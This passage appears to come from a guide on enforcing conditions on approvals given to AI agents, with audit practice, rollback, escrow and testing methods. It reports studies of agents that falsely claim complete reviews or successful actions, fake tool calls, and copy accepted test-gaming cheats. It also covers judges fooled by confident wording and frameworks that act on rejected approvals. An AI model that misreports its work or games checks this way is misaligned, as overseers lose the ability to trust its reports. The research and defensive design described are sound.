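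A log that the agent can edit is little better than the agent's own claim that it met the condition. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into agents that hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to game a test. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The harness should therefore write the log itself and store it where the agent can't change it.

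Repeating a test helps only if the facts may have changed or the first test may have been wrong. Asking the bank twice in one minute whether an account is open adds almost no information, but asking at approval and again just before payment could catch an account that closed in between.

### "Management says it is done" and "verified"

Internal auditors deal with this problem after every audit. They recommend a fix, a manager agrees to make it, and some months later the manager reports that it is done. Standard 15.2 of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) requires more than that report. As IIA-Australia's *Audit Action Close Out* (2025) explains, auditors must follow an established method to confirm that management has carried out the recommendation or its own action plan. They keep monitoring the action until someone formally closes it.

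When management says an action is done, that is a self-attestation. The action is "verified" only once an auditor has examined evidence, which can be much later. For example, if a manager introduces a rule that two people must sign every large payment, the rule exists from the first day, but an auditor may need to look at two months of payments to find out whether people follow it. *A brief guide to follow up*, from the accountants' professional body ACCA, advises audit teams to decide in advance how they will report actions that are complete but still need testing over a period. It also advises them to decide who may clear an action. Guidance from the IIA on an earlier standard describes a tracking record with separate entries for the status and the auditor's confirmation.

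A condition record could use the same separation, with a status of "reported" between "active" and "met". When the logistics agent says the receipt is on file, the program changes the status to "reported" but keeps the deadline timer running until the enforcer checks the receipt. If the warehouse filed the receipt on 16 March and the accounts manager checks it on 19 March, the condition was still met on time, so the record needs both dates.

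The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, publishes how often agencies carry out its recommendations. According to GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report Fiscal Year 2025*, agencies had implemented 77% of the recommendations from fiscal 2020 by the end of fiscal 2025, against a target of 80%. The rate was 70% the previous year, when GAO allowed agencies four years instead of five, so the extra year may explain much of the rise.

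GAO's staff must verify and document what an agency reports. They may interview officials, obtain documents, check the agency's databases or ask its inspector general for information. GAO doesn't rank these sources, though an interview with the official responsible is close to self-attestation. A senior executive and a separate quality office then review each recommendation that the staff consider implemented. Partial implementation doesn't count, so the 77% figure is conservative.

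Real progress can take years. In 2016, GAO recommended minimum opening hours for the call centres that serve student borrowers, and the Department of Education set them in October 2024.

### Agents that claim a complete review

Smyth and colleagues tested whether AI agents report their own work accurately. They gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready to launch, and planted defects in the files. All the files fitted within each model's context window, so the agents could have read everything. The prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review and did not encourage cheating.

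The researchers then compared each final report with the agent's tool calls. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. Even under this generous rule, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Saw part of every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Missed files and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
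| Missed files and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Missed files and claimed a full review | 409 | 58.2% |

Of the 774 incomplete reviews, 80.4% misled the reader by making a false claim or not mentioning the gap. The rate ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but a manager who reads such a report at least knows to order another review.

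Requiring the agent to use subagents improved coverage more than honesty. In 1,200 further runs with six models, the agent covered every file more often under this requirement. But when the review was still incomplete, it failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues chose large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. The rates probably don't apply to a short task such as filing one receipt. They are more relevant to a condition such as "review every contract with this supplier before renewing", where the work is long and dull and a false report has no consequences for the agent.

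For that condition, the harness could compare the list of contracts with the files the agent opened. This would catch most false claims in the study, but it wouldn't prove that the agent read the contracts properly. In 17.8% of the runs that covered every file, the agent read fewer than half the lines.

### Model judges that believe the report

A company might ask a second model to read the transcript and decide whether the first one finished the task. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested this on 9,876 customer-service runs from eight model families. The benchmark compares the final state of its database with the correct one, which shows whether a refund was recorded regardless of what the agent wrote. In one example, an airline agent told the customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

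The agents failed in 1,730 runs and falsely claimed success in 616 of those, which is about 36% of the failures and around 6% of all runs. GPT-5.2 falsely claimed success in 13% of its failed runs, and Qwen3-Max-Thinking did so in 79%. Qwen3-Max-Thinking often reasoned about why the action should have worked without checking whether it had. In a second benchmark, older models recorded "success" or "fail" in a database. They recorded "success" for 75.8% of the failed runs that had a recorded status.

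False claims were much rarer in telecom tasks, at 3% of failures, than in airline and retail tasks, at nearly half. This may be because the simulated customer in telecom tasks could check the result independently. But only one set of tasks allowed this check, and it had 15 false claims, so other differences could explain the gap.

Advani tested five judge models on a sample of 295 runs, using several prompts. The judges were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a random false success a higher suspicion score than a random true success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 0.64 when the agent's closing message was removed. Supplying the full task specification didn't improve on that. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the agent had finished.

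A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen in training. When each method could send 10% of runs to a person, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and the best judge found 13%. The classifier took about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for the judge.

The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and current models might do better. Half of the runs the classifier flagged at that setting were false alarms, and its score fell to about 0.7 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. In a small test, rewriting honest admissions of failure in a confident style changed the result in roughly 20 to 25% of cases, for both judges and classifiers. Both methods infer from indirect signs what a database query could establish, so a program should check the filing system directly for the delivery receipt.

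### Assay and claims that go stale

Evidence that was sound when someone checked it can be wrong a week later. *Assay* (Tiwari, Vass and Singh, 2026) describes a system that handles this problem for software. When an agent makes a claim about part of a program, such as "the tests pass", the system stores the command that ran, its exit code and a fingerprint of its output, even if the command failed.

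Only a reviewer or a human may issue a verdict on a claim, and nobody may judge their own. A reviewer can accept the claim, refute it, dispute it or pass it to a human. After three disputes, the claim goes to a human automatically. A human's attestation needs no reviewer, so this rule doesn't protect against a manager who attests carelessly.

Each claim is tied to a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does. The hash covers one module, or part of the program, and everything that module depends on. In simplified form:

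F(m) = H(h(m), F(d₁), …, F(dₖ))

Here h(m) is the hash of module m's own files, d₁ to dₖ are the modules it uses directly, and H combines them into a new hash. A claim about m is fresh only while F(m) has the value it had when the test ran.

Suppose a billing module uses a tax module, and the billing tests pass on Monday. If someone edits the tax module on Tuesday, F(tax) changes, which changes F(billing), so the claim goes stale even though nobody edited the billing code. Editing the help pages, which billing doesn't use, doesn't affect the claim.

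Tiwari and colleagues measured the cost on five open-source projects by picking four random modules to edit, 100 times for each project:

| What each claim is tied to | Claims to recheck | Outdated claims missed |
|---|---|---|
| The whole program | 100% | 0% |
| The module and its dependencies | 8–82% | 0% |
| The module alone | 2–57% | 23–68% |

The 0% in the middle row follows from the definition, because the same dependency map determined which claims were outdated. For most programming languages, Assay builds that map by searching for text patterns and can miss a dependency, which could make an outdated claim look fresh.

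The researchers also wrote twelve scripted scenarios that ran without an AI model. Assay passed the three honest ones and blocked the nine dishonest ones. In one dishonest scenario, the script broke the code, replaced the test that would have caught the fault with a placeholder, and got a careless reviewer's acceptance. Assay still blocked the change because fewer tests had run than before. The same people designed the tricks and the defences, so the perfect score is mainly evidence that each check works as intended. A reviewer can still accept tests that were weak from the start.

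The program could apply the same idea to the bank-account condition by tying the bank's confirmation to the account details in the supplier's file. Any edit to those details would then make the confirmation stale immediately. The seven-day limit would still be necessary, because the supplier could close the account at the bank without anything changing in the company's file.

### "Bounded Loops" and empty evidence

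A check can also fail because the checker is broken. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness in which a worker attempts a task, an independent check decides whether the work is acceptable, and a budget limits the number of attempts. The check doesn't read the worker's account of what it did, and the worker may not edit the check. The verdict can be pass, reject or unable to judge.

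"Reject" and "unable to judge" can be hard to tell apart, since a file that won't open may be the fault of the agent or the checking program. Bhardwaj and colleagues decide by who owns the file, which the person setting up the task declares beforehand. If the logistics agent files a blank or damaged receipt, the verdict is "reject", and the agent should try again. If the program can't open the company's own copy of order 552, the verdict is "unable to judge", and the program should stop and alert someone, because nothing the agent does to the receipt will help.

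The researchers learned this from their own mistakes, after 24 of their checkers returned "unable to judge" for empty or malformed work. As a result, workers lost the chance to correct simple errors, and 84 of 233 test cases dropped out of the accuracy figures, which then looked perfect because the hard cases no longer counted.

Calling an empty file the worker's responsibility doesn't guarantee that the check will reject it. Consider two possible tests for the receipt, where i is an item:

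- ∀i. (listed(i) → ordered(i)), meaning that every item on the receipt is on the order
- ∀i. (ordered(i) → listed(i)), meaning that every item on the order is on the receipt

A blank receipt passes the first test because it lists nothing that could be wrong, but it fails the second, which is the version in the condition record. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check "vacuous" if it passes whenever the thing it checks is absent. One of their checks was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for the types of citation in its reference list, so it passed an invented case from a series of law reports not on the list without examining it.

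The researchers found 47 vacuous checks in their own catalogue of 69 loops, all in code that had passed review. After repairing the checks, they damaged correct work in 209 ways, and the checks caught every case. When they tried new kinds of damage without changing the checks, 23.3% of the bad work got through. The first result was so good largely because they had repaired the checks using the same kinds of damage. A company that tests its receipt checker only with blank files could be falsely reassured in the same way.

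### When the evidence needs judgment

When a condition such as "use reasonable care in choosing the supplier" rests on a decision by the head of purchasing, the record should include the quotes and the reasons as well as the decision. Another person can then judge the same material without relying on the purchasing agent's summary.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that requirements that seem to need judgment can usually be turned into fixed tests. This is encouraging, but the flaws in their own checks show that such a test can easily fail to check what the requirement was meant to ensure.

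When no fixed test is enough, they allow a model judge only in combination with a program, and the work passes only if both accept it. For any piece of bad work:

P(both accept) ≤ P(program accepts)

Adding the judge therefore can't increase the number of bad cases that pass, even if an attacker fools it completely. If the program alone would accept 10 of 100 bad supplier choices, the program and judge together would accept at most 10. However, the judge may also reject good choices, which somebody then has to review.

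The guarantee is only as strong as the program's checks. If the program only counts the quotes, the judge is the only real check on whether they are serious offers. For an expensive purchase, the head of purchasing should still read the quotes.

### What to check when checking costs money

ACCA leaves audit teams to choose whether to follow up every recommendation, only certain categories, or a percentage. A check is worth making if:

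q × A > c

where q is the chance that the report is false, A is the loss the company would avoid by finding out, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose 6% of reported receipts are false, roughly the rate of false claims across all of Advani's customer-service runs, and finding out in time would save $5,000. The company should then be willing to spend up to $300 on the check. For a $30 order of printer paper, the limit is at most $1.80, which would pay for a program to look in the filing system but not for an accounts manager to spend ten minutes on it.

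Assay sets the amount of checking by risk. A small change needs passing tests on the edited modules. A wider one needs tests on every module it could affect, then a scan for exposed passwords and a more sceptical review. The riskiest changes also need a human's approval. Of the 195 modules in FastAPI, the largest of the five projects, 149 would need only the lightest checks when edited alone, and 8 would need human approval. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds are a policy choice, and they didn't test whether these levels catch more faults for the same effort.

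For supplier payments, a program could compare every receipt with the order, since each comparison costs almost nothing. The accounts manager could open the receipts for large advances and any that the program can't judge, and ask for a second warehouse count only when the quantities look wrong. Checking a random sample of the rest would show whether the program is missing anything.

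## What to do when a condition is not met

Suppose the logistics agent's report was wrong. At the end of 17 March, the program finds a receipt for 80 pumps under order 552 and nothing for the other 20, so the condition has not been met. The supplier already has the $40,000. The company can press the supplier for the missing pumps, try to recover some money or take no action, and it should have decided in advance who makes that choice.

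### Eight responses

This table lists the main responses in the order an enforcer would usually consider them, with suggested decision-makers for the supplier advance.

| Response | Effect | Who may choose it | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remind | Repeats the duty and its date | The program, automatically | Time of the reminder and any reply |
| Extend | Sets a later deadline | Accounts manager once, then finance director | Both dates and the reason |
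| Waive | Releases the condition | Finance director | The reason and the exact act covered |
| Suspend | Pauses the approval | Accounts manager | What would restart it |
| Revoke | Ends the approval | Finance agent or finance director | When it ended and which duties remain |
| Undo | Restores the earlier state | Someone with authority over the affected system | The state before and after |
| Compensate | Makes up for an effect that nobody can reverse | Accounts manager, within a limit | The loss and the amount recovered |
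| Withhold future approvals | Blocks new requests | Accounts manager, or the program under a fixed rule | The lapse and what would lift the block |

As with waivers, the purchasing agent and the logistics agent can ask for an extension but shouldn't be able to grant one.

Suspending or revoking an approval helps only if some of it is still unused. If the company had split the advance into two payments of $20,000, the accounts manager could have stopped the second. Revocation also leaves existing duties in place. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for testing agents that act for people and companies. Under its rules, revoking an authority prevents new use of it but doesn't erase a purchase or promise the agent has already made. Revoking the advance on 18 March therefore wouldn't release anyone from the receipt requirement.

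### The missed receipt from day to day

The response to the missing pumps might go like this:

- On 17 March, at the end of the day, the program marks the condition as lapsed, alerts the accounts manager and blocks the purchasing agent's next advance.
- On 18 March, the manager asks the warehouse, which confirms that only 80 pumps arrived. The supplier promises in writing to deliver the rest by 23 March.
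- On 19 March, the manager extends the deadline to 24 March. The status stays "lapsed", and the record shows both dates.
- On 22 March, a reminder prompts the logistics agent to contact the supplier, which now admits that it has no more pumps.
- On 24 March, the extension runs out. The purchasing agent asks for a waiver because 80 pumps are enough for now. The finance director refuses, since the company has paid for 20 pumps it doesn't have.
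- On 25 March, the manager claims a refund of $8,000, which is 20 pumps at $400 each.
- On 31 March, the refund reaches the company's account. The manager records it and lifts the block. The status is still "lapsed", because the full receipt never arrived.

The block applies to the purchasing agent even though the logistics agent now owes the receipt. Otherwise, the purchasing agent could avoid responsibility for overdue receipts by handing the orders to someone else. The block covers only advances, so the purchasing agent can still buy urgent parts and pay on delivery. This mild penalty is easier to impose than withdrawing a drug from patients, which the FDA has been slow to do.

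### When a deadline passes in silence

A program needs a default for when nobody replies. In Wang and colleagues' proposed method, a program marks each requirement as passed, failed or unknown, then allows the act, denies it, holds it or escalates it to someone with authority. It holds the act when a missing fact may still arrive, and records what is missing, what event should prompt a new decision, and a deadline. It also records whether it will deny the request, escalate it or leave it unresolved if the deadline passes, and the act does not go ahead in any of these cases.

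Under the bank-account condition, the request is denied if the bank has not replied by 15 March. Denial is better than an endless hold because it lets the purchasing agent start looking for another supplier.

If the reply arrives in time, the program checks every requirement again instead of resuming the old request. Suppose the finance agent withdraws its approval on 5 March and the bank confirms the account on 6 March. The program should deny the payment, even though it now has the confirmation it was waiting for. Wang and colleagues illustrate their rules with invented cases, so they can't say how many mistakes rechecking would prevent in practice.

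The delivery receipt needs a different default, because by 17 March there is no payment left to deny. The program should mark the condition as lapsed and start the block automatically. If it only sent an alert and the accounts manager was on holiday, nothing would happen. An alert that gets no answer within, say, two working days should go to the finance director.

However, the requester shouldn't be penalized because the enforcer hasn't responded. If a complete receipt is on file by the deadline but the manager hasn't checked it, the program should follow up with the manager, not the purchasing agent.

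Automatic cancellation is also a risky default for long jobs. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests that outside services could cancel an agent's tentative changes when a time limit expires, but leaves open how to do this without stopping slow but legitimate work.

### Undoing completed steps

Database researchers worked on a similar problem decades before AI agents. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, considered long jobs whose early steps take effect before the later ones finish. They called such a job a saga and gave each step T a compensating step C. The system then guarantees one of two sequences:

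- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ, if every step succeeds
- T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁, if the job stops after step j

Suppose T₁ takes $40,000 from the purchasing budget, T₂ orders the pumps and T₃ pays the supplier. If no pumps ever arrive, C₃ recovers the money, C₂ cancels the order and C₁ returns the money to the budget. C₁ has to add the recovered amount to the current budget, because restoring the old total would erase the deductions for any purchases made since. Garcia-Molina and Salem make the same point about airline seats, where cancelling a reservation means subtracting one from the current count because other passengers may have booked in the meantime.

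A saga can also recover by going forward, finishing the missing steps from a saved point. Extending the deadline to get the last 20 pumps was an attempt at this, and getting them would have been the better outcome if the company needed them.

Compensation can fail too, for example if the supplier is bankrupt. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest having an alternative procedure ready or asking a person to fix the problem, which they admit is inelegant but practical. Leaving a language model to improvise is riskier. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a model may hallucinate the inputs for a compensating call. A company can reduce this risk by writing the compensating step into the condition record before approving the act.

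The agent also needs permission to compensate for the original act, which *Agent libOS* (2026) treats as a separate operation that requires its own authorization. Somebody should first confirm that the original act happened. An error message from a remote service doesn't prove that the act failed, as *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out. For example, if a bank's reply gets lost and the payment program sends the money again, the company pays twice.

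### Acts that nobody can undo

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring something exactly:

- Someone has a complete record of the earlier state.
- Whoever is undoing the act can restore that state without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

The advance meets the first requirement but not the others. The company knows its old balance, but it can't take money out of the supplier's account, and the supplier may have spent the money. A refund is therefore compensation rather than a reversal of the payment.

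Disclosure can never meet the third requirement. If an agent emails a customer list to the wrong person, deleting the message doesn't make the recipient forget it. The company can warn the customers and ask the recipient to delete the list, much as Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem. They also mention firing a missile, after which there may be no second step that helps. Conditions on acts like these should be prior conditions wherever possible. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires explicit authorization for acts that nobody can compensate for.

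Such acts may be common. Waghmare and Sufi's draft catalogue covers 536 agent tools, of which 203 do more than read. They put 115 of those 203 in the least reversible of their five classes. These ratings are uncertain, though. When one of the two researchers reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, only 75 stayed the same, and 67 moved to a less reversible class.

Even a successful undo can erase other people's work. In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring a saved copy erased any edits that someone else had made since. Merging the versions preserved those edits when they were in separate paragraphs but left overlapping edits for someone to resolve. In a database test, deleting a table that an agent had created also deleted a row that another user had added, and the database then looked exactly as it had at the start.

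There is little evidence on how well agents handle unmet conditions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, found only 27 with a way to roll back changes. None measured whether an agent could reverse the effects of its tools after its authority had lapsed.

### Holding money until the condition is met

Recovering money is easier if the other side never had full control of it. With escrow, a third party holds the payment until the work is done. With collateral, the party doing the work puts up money that it loses if it fails. The protocol that de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026), in *RAILS*, specify would decide what happens to both when an AI agent does the work. Its decisions can lead to four end states:

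- released, when the provider gets the fee
- refunded, when the buyer gets the payment back
- slashed, when the provider loses collateral
- claim paid, when the buyer receives compensation for a covered loss

An agreement can also end without such a decision. The parties may cancel it, or the evidence may be too weak or disputed to settle the matter. If nobody submits evidence by the deadline, the agreement expires and counts as a default.

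In the paper's invented example, a coding agent has 24 hours to fix a fault that charges customers twice. The fee is $1,500 and the collateral is $500. The agent fixes the fault but adds an outside software package without the required approval. The protocol releases $1,300, keeps $200 for the cost of removing the package, and holds the collateral during a 24-hour appeal period. The decision stays provisional until that period ends and any dispute is settled. Partial payment is useful here because withholding the whole fee would be harsh on an agent that did the main job.

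Full escrow would suit the $40,000 advance less well, because the supplier probably wants the money early to buy parts and can't spend money in escrow. Collateral is a compromise. A $10,000 guarantee from the supplier's bank would cover the $8,000 for the missing pumps, but if no pumps had arrived, the company would still have had $30,000 to recover. A guarantee for the full amount would cover that too, but it could easily cost the supplier more than the advance is worth.

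Collateral doesn't work on the company's own purchasing agent, which has no money to lose. The closest equivalent is withholding future advances. RAILS also keeps a reliability record for each agent, which can affect how much checking and collateral its next job requires. An agent that delegates work is responsible for that choice as well as for its own performance, which supports keeping the block on the purchasing agent. RAILS is a specification, and de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan report no results from using it.

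### How exceptions turn a condition into a formality

Each extension can seem reasonable by itself. Suppose an accounts manager grants 90% of requests for another 14 days, and the agent keeps asking. The chance of at least six extensions in a row is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The deadline would then have moved by at least 12 weeks without anyone deciding that the receipt was optional, and it might be too late to claim anything from the supplier.

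A few limits make this harder:

- The record keeps the original deadline next to the new one, so that everyone can see how late the receipt is.
- The accounts manager can grant one extension of up to seven days. Further requests go to the finance director.
- Each request needs a new fact, such as a written delivery date.
- A waiver covers one condition on one act. Waiving the receipt for order 552 has no effect on order 553.
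- The company counts waivers by condition and by requester. If it waives more than, say, one receipt in five, it should either start enforcing the condition or stop attaching it.

RAILS is stricter because the parties can change signed terms only by signing a new agreement. That makes every change visible, but it is too much work for a receipt that is two days late.

Exceptions are sometimes justified, however. A condition may become pointless. If the company and the supplier had agreed on 10 March to reduce the order to 80 pumps, with a refund for the rest, a receipt for 100 would serve no purpose. A condition can also become impossible to meet, for example if a fire destroys the pumps before the warehouse can count them. Drug companies have faced a similar problem when a new standard treatment made their planned trial obsolete. In such cases, insisting on the original condition punishes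 the requester for something it can't change and may tempt it to invent the evidence.

Before granting a waiver, the finance director should ask whether the company would have approved the advance without the condition, knowing what it knows now. If so, the director can waive it. If not, the company needs a substitute that serves the same purpose. After the fire, that might be the carrier's signed delivery record, which would at least show that the supplier had sent the goods. Someone other than the requester should confirm that the original condition is impossible to meet, because an agent in a hurry could easily mistake a difficult condition for an impossible one.

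### What agents learn from seeing a cheat accepted

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) also describes an experiment with a requirement that nobody could honestly meet. Coding agents received problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade them to work around the tests and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made its program pass the faulty test anyway, for instance by returning the wrong answer for that input.

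Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The way the record presented the cheat made a large difference, as these results from separate experiments show:

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| A cheat labeled as accepted | 96% |
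| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat with no label and no statement about what gets accepted | 64% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who saw its decisions cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when an automatic label marked it as rejected. One explanation is that they could see from the record that the method worked, whatever the label.

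Warnings worked best before anyone had accepted the cheat. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one marked as accepted in the record.

It is less clear how long the effect lasts. In one experiment, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those who hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where no cheat was labeled "accepted", all 3,055 agents followed the rules on the second problem.

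Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. Accepted cheats also spread among the other OpenAI models and the two open models in the study. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid didn't test conditions that lapse without consequence. An agent that skips a receipt neglects a duty it could have performed, while Vaid's agents broke a rule to pass a test they couldn't pass honestly. The closest match in Vaid's study is the cheat with no label, which, like an unenforced lapse, leaves a record of what somebody did with no sign that anyone objected. A purchasing agent that looks through old orders and finds advances closed without receipts might plausibly take that as permission, but nobody has shown this.

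Still, some precautions take little effort. The program should promptly mark those old orders as "lapsed" rather than "closed", because the later reversal in Vaid's study only partly undid the effect of acceptance. The purchasing agent's instructions should also explain that the accounts manager will compare the receipt with the order, and avoid suggesting that filing any receipt closes the condition. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without having seen anyone else do it. When the instructions omitted that statement, 4 of 68 agents with an empty team record cheated.

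## Testing and auditing the whole approval system

The payment program, the receipt timer and the accounts manager's checks may each work when tested separately but fail together. The harness might lose an approved payment while it waits for the bank, or send the payment without starting the timer. A company can look for such faults by staging approvals and deliberately breaking part of the system. It can then audit a random sample of real approvals to estimate how often conditions lapse.

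### Two requirements for an approval system

*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets two requirements for approval systems. Refusal safety means that nothing a person has denied happens after the decision, even if the system later reverses it. Authorization completeness means that every approved action finishes within a set number of turns, provided it is still possible and its conditions still hold.

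At any moment, the unfinished work is:

P = A \ D

In P = A \ D, A is the set of actions the latest decision approves, D is the set already completed, and \ means "without". If the finance agent approves payments to two suppliers and only one has gone out, P contains the other payment. If the agent then withdraws its approval of that payment, P is empty.

A system can easily pass a test that checks only whether it prevents denied actions or only whether it completes approved ones. Deng and colleagues tried a program that did nothing, and it prevented all 100 denied actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones. A program that did everything had the opposite result. The researchers therefore ran each case twice from the same starting data, once with an approval and once with a rejection. They judged each run by the final state of the system and ignored what the agent said it had done.

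### Models that leave approved work unfinished

The first tests used retail customer service, where an agent might cancel an order or change a delivery address. Three models carried out 293 of 300 approved actions and none of the 300 denied ones. GPT-6.1 Sol completed 96 of its 100 approved actions, Claude Haiku 5.5 completed 97, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash completed all 100.

In one of the seven failures, GPT-6.1 Sol cancelled the first of two orders, then asked again about the second, which the user had already approved. In another, it confused the address on the customer's profile with the address on an order. A third was not clearly a mistake, because the model found a price difference and asked the user to confirm, which many customers would want.

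The models left 68 of 3,300 further approvals unfinished, or about 2%. They finished all 450 runs in which the prompt listed what the user had approved and what remained to be done. On the same 30 tasks without the list, GPT-6.1 Sol finished 142 of 150 runs. The unfinished runs came from so few tasks that the improvement could be due to chance, but the list is easy to add.

Deng and colleagues wrote the approval cases themselves and chose risky ones, so these rates don't predict how often agents fail in ordinary use. With only 100 rejections per model, a model with no observed failures could still have a true failure rate of up to 3.7%.

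### Harnesses that lose an approval or act on an old one

The next tests fixed the tool calls in advance, so any failure had to come from the software around the model. CrewAI, a framework for building teams of agents, failed to run 336 of 672 approved actions after a pause. It had saved the approval and the business data, but the approved step was no longer on its list of work to run. CrewAI correctly blocked all 672 rejected actions, so a company that tested only rejections would have found nothing wrong. After the researchers patched the scheduling code, all 672 approved actions ran.

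The 336 omissions came from repeating 42 retail tasks under different settings. They are repeated observations of one fault, and a company that never pauses its agents at the affected steps might never see it.

When a user approved two cancellations in a single reply, Google's Agent Development Kit carried out only one of them. This happened in all three tasks and with all three models. When the user sent the two approvals separately, both cancellations went through.

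The test closest to the supplier advance used Agno, another agent framework. A user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account, and another authorized payment then used up the reserve before the transfer went out. Agno made the transfer anyway in all four cases, whichever model was running. Four constructed cases can't establish a failure rate, but they show that Agno didn't recheck the condition when it made the transfer, which commit-time authorization would require. In four other cases, the user sent a message withdrawing approval for one transfer and approving a different one, but Agno sent the old transfer before it processed the message.

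### Workflows that ignore a rejection

Many companies connect their applications with n8n, a tool for building automated workflows, and people share their workflows publicly. Deng and colleagues started with a collection of 5,606 workflows and selected 100 with approval steps they could interpret. They were able to compare an approval with a rejection in 59 of these.

After a rejection, 55 of the 59 stopped and 4 went ahead. Three never checked the answer. One of these sent a reply to a customer, one queued a video for production, and one published a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection path, then wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four contained an approval step, so an inspector who only checked that the diagram had one would have passed them.

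Four in 59 is 6.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.7% to 16.2%. Even that wide interval assumes a random sample, but the researchers picked workflows that were easy to interpret.

### A test plan for the supplier advance

Five tests cover most of the ways an approval can go wrong after the finance agent grants it. Each should run in a copy of the system with test accounts, so no real money moves.

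| Test | How to stage it | Correct result | Failure in the logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a condition fail | Lower the reserve to $95,000 after the approval but before the payment | The payment program withholds the money | A payment with a later time than the drop in the balance |
| Delay it | Hold back the bank's confirmation until 16 March | The request expires at the end of 15 March | A payment without a confirmation, or a request still waiting on 16 March |
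| Revise it | Withdraw approval for account 4471 and approve account 4472 | Only account 4472 gets paid, once the bank confirms it | A payment with the old approval's ID |
| Restart the system | Stop the harness just after the bank accepts the payment | One payment and one running receipt timer | Two payments, or a payment with no timer |
| Hand over the work | Give order 552 to another agent before the receipt arrives | The new agent's input contains the condition, and the record names that agent | The condition is missing or weaker in the new agent's first input |

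The company should also run each test without the fault, and again with a refusal in place of the approval. Otherwise, a payment program that never pays anyone would pass the first two tests.

The test software needs its own record of when each fault occurred. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes injecting faults at the boundaries between agents and their tools, with a separate log of every fault. In *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, Xu (2026) tried to lose or delay the reply to an agent's action in 500 trials on each of two machines, but had no direct proof that this had happened. Xu had to class those trials as unknown and run a new set.

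While an approval is paused, every action that depends on it should wait. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six agent frameworks and found that in all five that ask for approval before an action, another action in the same step could run during the pause. By the time a person clicked "reject", that action had already happened. The log shows this fault as an action timed between the pause and the decision. With live models on tasks that could trigger the fault, an action ran during the pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the fault did not appear. A test should therefore request two actions at once.

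Approvals can also fail when two copies of a program resume the same paused task. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) sent one approval to several processes at once, and in most configurations of the LangGraph framework, each process carried out the approved action. The action happened only once when the answers arrived one after another, so a test that never sends two together would miss the problem. LangGraph also saved a second, different answer to the same question but never used it, so a revised decision in the log doesn't prove that the system followed it.

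The test should include as many handovers as real use does. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, gave agents 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user had reserved some actions for explicit approval. A single agent took a reserved action in at most 1% of tasks. Systems with one level of supervising agents did so in 2.7% of tasks, and those with three levels in 19.8%. The deeper systems also had more agents, so depth may not explain the whole increase.

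Testers should read the handover notes as well as check the final action. In one test by Sun and colleagues, repeated summarizing weakened 97.2% of the blocking conditions, but the next agent took a forbidden action in only 31.9% of cases. Testers who checked only actions would have missed most of the damaged notes.

Canale proposes a useful test of the whole chain but did not run it. The test follows one open condition through every stage and checks that its status changes only when someone supplies the required evidence. Tests that involve a model need repeating. When Canale ran the same 15 projects three times with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the model passed 11 or 12 each time, but only 9 projects passed in all three runs. The failures were in how the model quoted evidence, not wrong approvals.

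### Finding the fault from the logs

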